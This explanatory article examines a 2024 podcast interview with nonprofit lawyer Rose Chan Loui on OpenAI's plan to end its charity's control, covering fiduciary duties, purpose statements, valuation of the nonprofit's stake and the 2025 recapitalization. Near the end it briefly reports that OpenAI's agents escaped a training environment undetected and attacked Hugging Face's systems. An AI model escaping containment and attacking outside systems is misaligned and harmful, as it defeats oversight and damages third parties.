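# Rose Chan Loui's 2024 interview on OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

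## The interview and the company structure it examined

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a business under its legal control to raise money from investors. By the autumn of 2024 investors valued the business at $157 billion, and OpenAI was preparing to end the charity's control of it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers with social impact, released a podcast interview about the plan on 27 November 2024. The host, Rob Wiblin, interviewed Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They mostly discussed what the charity would be giving up and what it should get in return.

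OpenAI never carried out the plan in the form discussed in the interview. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit (renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025) still controls the for-profit and held 26 per cent of its shares when the new arrangement took effect. The interview took place when the nonprofit looked likely to lose control and nobody had settled what it should receive in return.

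### Chan Loui and the 2024 article

According to UCLA Law's profile page, *Rose Chan Loui*, Chan Loui worked on litigation and tax at the law firm Latham & Watkins, then on tax disputes at the oil company ARCO, and co-founded a tax-dispute group at Deloitte. She later advised nonprofits at a firm that specialises in them, and is now the founding executive director of UCLA Law's Lowell Milken Center on Philanthropy and Nonprofits. She had decades of practice with charities, but she told Wiblin that she was no expert on public benefit corporations or valuation. Several of the interview's best-known arguments are Wiblin's, and she agrees with them or adds to them.

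Wiblin introduced her by mentioning "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", an article she had published earlier in 2024 with Ellen Aprill and Jill Horwitz. Aprill is an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School. Horwitz is the UCLA centre's faculty director and, according to UCLA Law, was the reporter (in effect, lead drafter) for the American Law Institute's restatement of the law of charities.

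The article responded to the crisis of November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a summary for a Columbia Law School blog (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), complained that the press had focused on the wrong party. It argued that every OpenAI entity existed to serve the nonprofit's purpose and that the directors were responsible for protecting that purpose. If they fired Altman because they could no longer supervise him, it argued, they were doing their job. Almost all of the employees threatened to quit unless he returned, but the summary said their protest would have meant more if they had not had a stake in a business then worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

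Aprill and colleagues also noted that a new board might dissolve the nonprofit or rewrite its purpose to suit the business. Either step would typically require notice to regulators, and the existing assets would have to stay in charitable use. But regulators had depleted budgets, and Aprill and colleagues warned that defending the charity against so strong a profit motive would probably be a "heroic task". Under the plan that emerged later in 2024, OpenAI would instead keep the nonprofit but end its control of the business.

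### A charity with a business beneath it

A charity in American law is an organisation without owners. It states a purpose in its founding documents, and tax law exempts it from income tax in exchange for serving that purpose. Its assets cannot leave the charitable sector. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, explained for the Associated Press that when a for-profit company takes over a charity's work, the company generally has to pay fair market value for the assets to another charity. The usual word for this, "conversion", is misleading because a charity can only sell what it holds. It can never turn into something else, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* points out.

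The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, but a charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe it to the charity in light of its purpose. Delaware's leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The case is central to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which law professors, former OpenAI employees and nonprofit groups oppose OpenAI's plan.

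OpenAI, Inc. was a charity of this kind, formed in Delaware to develop AI for the public's benefit. It hoped to raise $1 billion in donations, but had raised about $130 million by 2019, Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours. Other published figures are close. The open letter gives $130.5 million, and OpenAI (2024), in a statement on its structure, counted $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, plus discounts and credits for computing. In 2019, OpenAI estimated that it would need something like $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which donations would not cover. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

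In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or labour and share the profits without managing it. OpenAI LP's limited partners were its investors and employees. Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the partnership, which then employed about 100 people.

The partnership then set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, as the operating company. Microsoft invested in that subsidiary, beginning with $1 billion in 2019. It is not entirely clear what Microsoft received in return. Aprill and colleagues called it a minority owner of the operating company, and OpenAI's website once used the same phrase. Chan Loui said that OpenAI changed the wording in December 2023 to say that Microsoft had only a "profits interest", a claim on earnings without ownership. She suspected that questions from antitrust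 authorities prompted the change. The operating agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The nonprofit owned and controlled another company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was both general partner of the partnership and manager of the operating company. Chan Loui called it a "disregarded entity", meaning that the tax authorities treat it as part of its owner. The nonprofit's board therefore directed the general partner, which directed everything below it. This authority did not depend on the nonprofit's share of the profits, so its control and its financial interest need to be priced separately. Chan Loui believed that newer investors had come in through further subsidiaries, but she had no clear view of those.

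It is ordinary for a charity to have a for-profit subsidiary. Chan Loui said a charity could own a spaghetti factory, pay tax on its income and spend the rest on charitable work. In the cases she knew, though, the charity owned all or nearly all of the subsidiary. At OpenAI, the outside investment was so large that it overwhelmed the nonprofit parent. Neither she nor Wiblin thought OpenAI had been wrong to take the money. He said that an OpenAI funded only by donations would have become irrelevant, and she agreed.

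### Five protections

Chan Loui listed five features that she thought OpenAI had designed with care to protect the purpose:

1. The nonprofit had complete control of the for-profit, through the general partner.
2. The nonprofit's board was committed to the nonprofit's purpose, which OpenAI described in public as AGI that is broadly beneficial.
3. A majority of the directors had to be independent, which OpenAI took to mean that they held no equity in it.
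4. Investors and employees could earn only up to a cap, and everything above the cap went to the nonprofit.
5. Microsoft and the other investors would have no rights to profits or technology from AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) named nearly the same features, with AGI "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and told senators that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. It is therefore hard to argue that Chan Loui saw promises in the documents that OpenAI hadn't made. This doesn't show whether the protections worked, and at least two of them were weaker than they sound.

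OpenAI's (2019) announcement of the partnership went further on board independence than Chan Loui's summary. It said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and that only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. But a test based only on equity misses other ties. Chan Loui noted that Altman counted as independent because he held no equity, although he had interests in companies that were OpenAI's partners. Wiblin remarked that it is hard to call the chief executive independent of OpenAI in any commonsense way.

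Chan Loui said of Microsoft's profit cap that "we know it's 100 times" the investment, but the public record does not support this. OpenAI set the multiple of 100 for its first round of investors and expected lower ones later, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that also quotes Altman as saying the cap was in "single digits" by 2021. Her figure is probably too high, and if so, the nonprofit's share would begin sooner than she assumed.

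All five protections also depended on directors who were willing and able to use them, and November 2023 suggested that their ability was limited. The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. In its summary of the interview, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, 80,000 Hours concluded that the nonprofit had "arguably lost practical control" at that point. "Arguably" seems right, because the nonprofit still had all its formal powers, and the investors evidently thought them real enough to want them gone.

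### The 2024 plan

Chan Loui told Wiblin that OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, which it would have to return if the restructuring took longer than two years. She said the new investors wanted the profit caps removed, at least for themselves. Under the plan, the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit no longer controlled.

Chan Loui spoke of the plan as something OpenAI had announced, but it had not yet done so. In October, Beaty had reported, from an unnamed source, that OpenAI was considering a PBC and that the board had made no final decision. OpenAI published its own plan on 27 December, a month after the interview, and confirmed her main point. It wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would receive shares and hire a staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and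 science. OpenAI said it needed the change to raise capital, because rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and investors at that scale wanted conventional equity.

The refund condition was also real, but it may have been narrower than it sounded. In a court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain, OpenAI said that investors in its recent rounds could withdraw funding commitments or redeem their money with interest if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". A company can do that by dropping profit caps and still answer to a nonprofit. OpenAI did roughly this. It removed the caps in October 2025, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported, and the nonprofit stayed in control.

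As proposed in 2024, however, the plan would have removed most of what was on Chan Loui's list. It would have ended the nonprofit's control, and with it the rule that the people running the business put the purpose first. In a later comparison, *Not for Private Gain* found that the proposal did not require a majority of independent directors or give the nonprofit a role in governing AGI.

### What a PBC's directors must do

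A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders and a public benefit written into its charter. California uses almost the same name for a type of nonprofit, and Chan Loui warned listeners not to confuse the two. She said the law allows a PBC not to maximise profit, and called its goal of doing good "aspirational". Wiblin said the business would merely have given itself permission to care about something other than profit.

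Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. OpenAI described the duty in similar terms, also as a requirement. Calling it "permission" is therefore wrong, and calling it "aspirational" makes it sound weaker than it is in the text of the law.

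Her contrast with a charity is much better supported. As the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes, the law does not tell PBC directors how much weight to give each interest, and the board decides both how to weigh them and what to report. According to Not for Private Gain, the directors owe no duty that the intended beneficiaries could enforce; only shareholders can sue, and most would sue for more profit. The nonprofit would also have been a shareholder, and might have sued for the opposite reason. Chan Loui understood that a PBC files a report every year, but Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, which need not be published.

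The old for-profit's operating agreement put the mission above all else, as Not for Private Gain stressed in a follow-up letter. A PBC's directors have no such primary duty unless the company writes one into its charter. Moving to a PBC would therefore have made the mission one legal priority among several, in addition to ending the nonprofit's control.

### $19 million against $157 billion

The nonprofit had the most to lose from the plan and very little money to contest it. Chan Loui cited a 2022 figure of about $19 million for its assets, against a business worth $157 billion, some 8,000 times as much. "It definitely looks like the tail is wagging the dog," she said. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed two weeks before the interview came out, the nonprofit reported a newer figure of $22.7 million in assets at the end of that year, and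 two employees during it.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $157 billion is a market value and the $19 million is an accounting total that leaves out most of what the nonprofit's rights over the for-profit would have sold for. The $19 million therefore doesn't measure the nonprofit's wealth, but it does give an idea of what the nonprofit could spend on its own lawyers, bankers and staff while it negotiated with a business that had just raised $6.6 billion. The directors were part-time, as Wiblin pointed out, and had few people to call on. Chan Loui said the employees who once worked for the nonprofit had moved to the for-profit and now had a financial interest in it.

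## Whether the nonprofit could give up control and keep to its purpose

The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its charitable purpose, so they could not simply seek the best price, as they might in an ordinary sale. They first had to decide whether giving up control would serve that purpose. The answer depends on what the purpose was, and OpenAI had stated it in writing in at least three ways.

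### Three statements of purpose

In the November interview with 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui took the nonprofit's legal purpose from the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware in 2015. In it, the nonprofit undertook to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also promised that the technology would benefit the public and that it would seek to make it open source "when applicable". When OpenAI registered with California's attorney general, it gave its aim as research on digital intelligence that would do the most good for everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Chan Loui thought the California wording more aspirational and relied on the Delaware text. She said the original purpose still bound the directors, and they had "not changed it, so far".

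OpenAI had in fact amended the certificate on 23 April 2020, according to a footnote in *Not for Private Gain*, and the purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Chan Loui read out this version as the current one in February 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party*, so this purpose was already in force when she and Wiblin first talked. It also mentions conducting or funding AI research as one way of reaching that goal. She guessed that OpenAI had adopted the stricter wording when the big investors came in, which roughly fits the dates.

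Under the 2015 wording, funding research is the purpose, so a deal that brings in more research money serves it almost by definition. Chan Loui reasoned this way in saying that OpenAI was probably still complying when it set up the for-profit. Her reasoning holds for 2019, when the old certificate still applied. Under the 2020 wording, research is only a means, so the directors have to ask whether giving up control makes it more likely that AGI will benefit everyone, and more money doesn't settle that question. Chan Loui relied on the older text in November, which made the plan look easier to justify than it was.

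### The argument from capital

Chan Loui had not heard what OpenAI was telling regulators in November, so she and Wiblin worked out what it would probably say. Their reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. The nonprofit can fulfil its purpose only if OpenAI builds AGI.
2. Building AGI takes far more capital than donors will give.
3. Investors will not supply that capital while the nonprofit is in control.
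4. Control therefore defeats the purpose, and the nonprofit should exchange it for resources it can use in some other way.

Chan Loui asked what OpenAI would do if investors would not put in more money on the old terms. Rivals such as Google might also develop AGI before OpenAI does.

OpenAI made much the same case in May 2025, after nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that GPT-3 (2020) had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018). Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year. Neither Wiblin nor Chan Loui disputed the need for capital.

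The claim about investors is weaker. Wiblin asked whether SoftBank or some other group might still invest for a return of up to 100 times its money, and Chan Loui suggested looking beyond technology companies to financial investors. OpenAI later told California that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because the structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". That complaint was about what investors would own, and OpenAI made it while defending a plan that kept the nonprofit in control. Investors went along with that plan, so they would accept nonprofit control, at least in the looser form they ended up with. Nobody tested whether they would have accepted the old form of control without the profit caps.

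Wiblin also suggested that the nonprofit could give up 1 per cent of the business for cash and hire its own staff. At a valuation of $157 billion, 1 per cent would have come to about $1.6 billion, some 80 times the nonprofit's reported assets. That might have paid for a board able to use the control it had, though not for AGI. Wiblin conceded that the business and its investors would not want a nonprofit with independent staff and its own opinions, which explains why nobody offered such a deal. The directors were still obliged to ask for one, because they owed their duty to the purpose and not to the investors.

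### Whether the purpose requires building AGI

Not for Private Gain disputed the first step of the argument. It said that although OpenAI was trying to build AGI, its mission was to make AGI go well. The signatories quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". They also cited the OpenAI Charter, which sets out OpenAI's principles for pursuing its mission. OpenAI says there that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. If OpenAI could fulfil its purpose by helping another project instead of competing with it, that purpose doesn't require OpenAI to build AGI first.

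Chan Loui did not question this step in November, when she imagined herself as one of the directors and described their purpose as developing AGI. By February she doubted it. OpenAI seemed to her to be "conflating" its purpose of benefiting humanity with developing AGI for its own sake. She said OpenAI did not call itself an AGI development company anywhere in the certificate, and that developing AGI would not be enough to earn a tax exemption, because everybody else was doing it too. She thought OpenAI's best reply would be that winning the race would in itself benefit humanity.

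OpenAI's response to the petition shows how easily the two ideas are confused. Early on, its lawyers describe the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is the version in the certificate. Later they describe it as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity", which is the version the argument from capital depends on.

This objection does not defeat the argument, because the signatories accepted that building AGI was part of OpenAI's strategy. The organisation that builds AGI is best placed to make it safe, and OpenAI wrote in its Charter that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI could therefore say that humanity will be better off if it builds AGI before Google or a company in China does. But then it has to show that it is the better developer. Not for Private Gain listed reasons to doubt this, including a broken promise to give a safety team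 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. The signatories added that OpenAI differed from its competitors most in its legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. If the concern is that China will get there first, a nonprofit could lend its staff and computers to another American company.

The plan's other half, in which the nonprofit would turn to general charitable work, was even harder to defend. Chan Loui explained in February that a charity can redirect its existing assets to a new purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful (meaning that the charity has more assets than the purpose needs). She thought only "impracticable" was arguable, and that it would be hard to establish. Even then, the new purpose has to stay as close as possible to the old one. Many charities make changes easier by adding a catch-all clause that covers any lawful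 charitable purpose, but OpenAI had not.

Chan Loui suspected that OpenAI was copying the nonprofit hospitals and health insurers that became for-profit in the 1990s and left behind large grantmaking foundations. But those foundations had to keep working on health. By the same logic, a nonprofit that gave up control of OpenAI would still have had to work on AI.

### The "priceless" argument

Wiblin doubted that any price would make up for the loss of control. He said OpenAI was among the companies most likely to build AGI, so control gave the nonprofit a chance, which he put loosely at 20 per cent, to hire staff and direct the major decisions itself. If it took money instead, it could only make grants. Foundations in this field had struggled to give away more than a few billion dollars, because there are limits to how fast areas such as AI governance can grow and much of the important work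 happens inside governments and AI companies.

Chan Loui agreed, and said she had been thinking more in "dollars and cents". She concluded that the nonprofit was important because it sat in the middle of the company doing the work, and that once outside it would be much like any corporate foundation. Not for Private Gain later compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

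Wiblin also pointed out that technical safety research now needed expensive hardware, so a foundation with cash could usefully spend far more than it could have five years earlier. Chan Loui wondered whether an independent nonprofit might back a different developer that it thought safer. Wiblin said he wasn't sure that selling control would be worse than keeping it, but he thought anyone representing the nonprofit should argue that its position was almost irreplaceable.

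One objection is that the nonprofit had little control in practice. Wiblin said a director might reasonably think that too many forces were set against the board, and that the nonprofit might do more good with cash. Chan Loui was not sure that the directors could act independently, or that they were doing so. Control that the board cannot exercise does little for the nonprofit's purpose, and the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 suggests that the board could not exercise it.

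But the causes of the board's weakness were fixable. It had part-time directors, hardly any staff and, as Chan Loui later stressed, no assurance that the company would give it full and candid information. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to ensure that the board got a budget, staff and prompt answers from management, and that most directors had no direct or indirect interest in the for-profit. Until someone tried these changes, the board's weakness was at least as good a reason to repair its control as to sell it.

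### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. In its response to the petition ten days later, OpenAI argued that this was neither a sale nor a conversion. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission.

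Chan Loui and Wiblin recorded 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* the day after the announcement. She found it encouraging but asked, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" She noticed that OpenAI had taken care not to say that the nonprofit would be the largest shareholder or hold a majority.

Wiblin worried that the nonprofit would lose the power to give the business orders, which it had through the general partner. Chan Loui thought the lawyers could solve this by giving the nonprofit a contractual right to veto dangerous work, or extra votes even if it owned only a minority of the shares. She was willing to see the profit caps go if the nonprofit got enough in return, which for her meant control over how OpenAI developed AI. When Wiblin said that the nonprofit's purpose was not to develop AGI, she added that even directors who thought OpenAI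 was the best developer would constantly have to balance being first against being careful.

A week after the announcement, Not For Private Gain (2025) gave Wiblin's worry a legal basis. Under Delaware law, shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions, but do not manage the company. Choosing the directors would not be enough either, because anyone the nonprofit put on the PBC's board would still have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit could dismiss a director for favouring profit, but the replacement might be legally bound to make the same choice. The signatories wanted the PBC's charter to put the mission first in all decisions, and wanted the nonprofit, or some other body, to have the power to enforce this.

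### What control consists of now

The final terms gave them part of this. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit holds special Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that can vote on directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, so a future board could again consider giving up control, and it would face the same test of purpose.

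The nonprofit's strongest powers concern safety and security. On these issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to an AI model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC must also lend the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for free, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. This is close to what Chan Loui had asked for in May, and on paper it fixes much of the board's old weakness.

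On everything else, the nonprofit has less control than before. The PBC's directors weigh the mission against other interests. The nonprofit can replace them but cannot manage the business itself. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the signatories regretted that the rule putting the mission first did not cover matters such as lobbying, and that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI. They also complained that a key document on the committee's powers was not public. They still judged the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, though contrary to the mission.

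They also found a gap in that other shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26 per cent against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for it, so the danger is small for now. It would grow if new share issues shrank the nonprofit's stake.

The purpose itself survived, since the memorandum keeps the mission as the certificate states it. But Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the governance of mission-driven organisations at Tufts University, objected in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* that OpenAI had emptied its mission statement of meaning. It had dropped the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The purpose that Chan Loui read out in February 2025, before the recapitalization, contained neither, so Ebrahim's complaint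 applies more to how OpenAI describes itself than to what legally binds its directors. Bret Taylor (2026), who chairs the nonprofit's board, used the certificate's wording in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Most of the directors who hold these powers also sit on the PBC's board, which they are meant to supervise. When the recapitalization took effect, the only exception was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the safety committee. To dismiss the PBC's board for neglecting the mission, most of the nonprofit's directors would have to dismiss themselves. Ebrahim asked how a board can oversee itself. Not For Private Gain warned that the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors would mean almost nothing if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company.

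The overlap should do less harm on safety, where the directors must put the mission first in both roles. On other matters, the same person owes the nonprofit loyalty to its purpose and owes the PBC a balance between purpose and profit. The memorandum's remedy, yearly training on these duties from the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, seems weak for a conflict of this size.

The memorandum also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, which might have meant that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's board, but OpenAI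 added a new director instead.

OpenAI Report Card, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, accepted that the appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but did not accept that it met the intent. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now did not also sit on the PBC's board, and two finance executives who arrived in July had joined both boards.

Two directors cannot outvote nine, so Christiano's appointment probably matters more for the committee's expertise than for the balance of the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify.

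In July 2026 news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a training environment undetected and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's power to halt releases does not help with an accident during training. Its remit also covers how OpenAI develops its models, but Not For Private Gain had warned in November 2025 that part-time directors could not realistically oversee that work without full-time staff and outside experts.

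## What the nonprofit's profits and control were worth

Wiblin pointed out that in November 2024 nobody was arguing that OpenAI's business could leave the nonprofit without paying for it. The hard part was setting the price, and Chan Loui had heard figures from about $37 billion to about $80 billion. She said the higher figure was half of the business's $157 billion valuation, and that the rest was a job for investment bankers.

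### Intellectual property, profits and control

Chan Loui thought a valuer would have to consider the nonprofit's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), its interest in future profits, and its control of the business. She described the $37 billion as payment for the IP, whereas Wiblin treated $37.5 billion as an offer of shares for everything. Neither gave a breakdown.

Adding the full value of the intellectual property to the full value of the profits would count the same money twice, because a technology is worth roughly what its owner can earn from it.

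The nonprofit's control also affected its profits, because its board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Once the board declared AGI, Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology, and Chan Loui said that everything would then belong to the nonprofit. This gave the nonprofit a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. She added that no one really agreed on what AGI was, and Altman had called it a moving target. The power to declare AGI was worth a lot, but how much depended on whether a declaration would hold up if Microsoft disputed it.

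### Who got paid first

Investors and employees had first claim on the profits, up to their caps, and the nonprofit got whatever remained. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was due nearly half of OpenAI's returns until it reached its cap. Chan Loui said that if Microsoft had invested $10 billion and could earn 100 times that, it could take $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, and it was not the only investor. Wiblin had heard estimates that the nonprofit would start to receive profits after as little as $200 billion.

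The multiple of 100 applied to the first round of investors, and evidence from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft suggests that Microsoft's was far lower. The University of Michigan, an early investor, had a target of $2 billion, or 100 times its $20 million investment, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the company's total investment of $13 billion.

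The $92 billion was probably Microsoft's cap rather than a forecast, although Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a goal. A footnote in the memo raised it by 20 per cent a year from 2025, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports of the same yearly increase in the cap. If the $92 billion was the cap, Chan Loui's $1 trillion was about eleven times too high.

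The cap grew by a fifth each year, though, which worked against the nonprofit. If Microsoft had taken nothing out, its cap would have passed $1 trillion after 14 increases. Wiblin expected OpenAI to reinvest its profits for a very long time, and he did not think that discounting for the delay was the main difficulty in valuing the nonprofit's claim. But the delay mattered a lot, because the cap would keep growing in the meantime.

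### A small chance of enormous profits

Wiblin argued that the nonprofit's claim on OpenAI's profits could be very valuable even if it would probably pay nothing. If the nonprofit were owed all profits above $1 trillion, it would get nothing from a certain profit of $200 billion. But if OpenAI had a 1 per cent chance of making $100 trillion and otherwise made nothing, the nonprofit would have a 1 per cent chance of getting $99 trillion. Its claim would then have an expected value of $0.99 trillion, before any discount for the wait.

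His two cases differ in average profit as well as in risk, but his argument holds even when the averages are equal. A guaranteed profit of $1 trillion has the same average as a 1 per cent chance of $100 trillion, but it would leave the nonprofit with nothing. Uncertainty helped the nonprofit because its share could not fall below zero, and it would receive nearly all of an extremely large profit.

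The value of the nonprofit's claim then depends on the probability of $100 trillion in profits, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. The claim is worth $990 billion if that probability is 1 per cent but $99 billion if it is 0.1 per cent, and no valuer has the evidence to choose between those probabilities. Lowering the threshold above which the nonprofit receives profits hardly changes these figures, but it matters more when profits are smaller. A 10 per cent chance of $500 billion in profits is worth $30 billion to the nonprofit if the threshold is $200 billion, and nothing if it is $1 trillion.

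Chan Loui inferred that the investors expected to exceed the cap because they wanted it removed. If they had thought 100 times their investment was enough, she said, they wouldn't have bothered to argue. This inference is weak, because an investor who sees even a small chance of exceeding a cap would want it gone, and OpenAI said that investors also disliked the unusual terms. But she was probably right about Microsoft. When the caps were removed in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft and OpenAI Finally Finalize Their Terms of Divorce*. That was already well above Microsoft's $92 billion cap, and above the $110 billion that the cap would have reached after one yearly increase.

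### The control premium

Buyers usually pay more per share for a controlling stake in a company, because it lets them choose the company's managers and strategy. Wiblin put this control premium at 20 to 40 per cent, and Chan Loui had also heard 40 per cent. She understood that the nonprofit's own lawyers agreed it was owed a premium. The premium would raise a price of $37.5 billion to between $45 billion and $52.5 billion, and a price of $78.5 billion, half of $157 billion, to between about $94 billion and $110 billion.

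These sums probably understate what control was worth, even without the argument that it was priceless. The usual percentages come from companies where votes are tied to shares of the profits, but the nonprofit had complete control whatever its share. If its claim on profits had been worth nothing, a 40 per cent premium on that claim would also have been nothing, but its board could still have dismissed the chief executive. The premium alone would be $31 billion to $63 billion if it were calculated on the whole $157 billion business. Wiblin also expected the percentage to be higher than usual, because people care more about who controls OpenAI than about who controls a furniture company.

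### Putting control up for auction

Wiblin suggested valuing control by asking what governments and companies such as Google and Microsoft would bid for it if all of them could. Chan Loui found this interesting but doubted that Microsoft would allow such a sale. She also wondered whether anyone would have control after the nonprofit gave it up. If ownership was spread among many investors, no single investor would gain control or have a reason to pay for it.

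The auction could set a price for something that nobody was buying. The nonprofit would still lose just as much, and the investors would together gain from being rid of it. Wiblin therefore added a second test, that the nonprofit should refuse any price too low to make up for the damage to its mission. He also thought the price should reflect what the business would be worth once free of the nonprofit, not its lower value under nonprofit control. That is a strong opening position in a negotiation, because the higher value exists only if the nonprofit agrees to leave, though ordinary bargainers would probably split the difference between the two values.

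On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake. Wiblin and Chan Loui recorded 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* the next day. She said the board didn't have to accept the bid but would have to explain why it preferred something else, so the bid set a kind of floor under the price. Until then, she had been hearing figures of $30 billion to $40 billion.

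Musk's offer equalled half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation, plus a 24 per cent premium, so it fell within the range that the interview's numbers imply. But by then SoftBank was discussing an investment that valued OpenAI at $260 billion. The offer was only about 37 per cent of that, and Chan Loui wasn't sure it was high enough.

Musk's bid was poor evidence of what a neutral buyer would pay, because he owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. Chan Loui said most people saw the bid as a tactic to stop OpenAI from buying out the nonprofit cheaply. Musk had not said whether he was offering cash. She said the board could weigh the bid's effect on the nonprofit's purpose as well as the money. Musk promised to return the nonprofit to its original purpose, but he would probably have wanted to choose most of its directors. The board unanimously rejected the bid the same month he made it.

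### The health-insurer precedent

The closest precedent Chan Loui offered was the conversion of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers in the 1990s, which moved their charitable assets into foundations. The 1996 conversion of the insurer Blue Cross of California created two foundations with about $3 billion between them. The California HealthCare Foundation received the shares in the new company, WellPoint, and had to sell them gradually and give 80 per cent of the proceeds to the other foundation, the California Endowment.

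Blue Cross was much easier to price than OpenAI. It owned about 80 per cent of WellPoint, whose shares already traded on the stock exchange, and no investor had a claim on the profits ahead of it. Even so, Chan Loui said her colleague Horwitz, an expert on these conversions, had warned that a couple of the resulting foundations were large but should have received a lot more.

### The 26 per cent stake

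In October 2025 the nonprofit received 26 per cent of the for-profit's shares, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The interview's range of $37.5 billion to $78.5 billion was 24 to 50 per cent of the company's value in November 2024, so the nonprofit's percentage was near the bottom of that range. The stake was worth more than the interview's dollar range only because OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled, to about $500 billion. At the November 2024 valuation, 26 per cent would have been worth about $41 billion.

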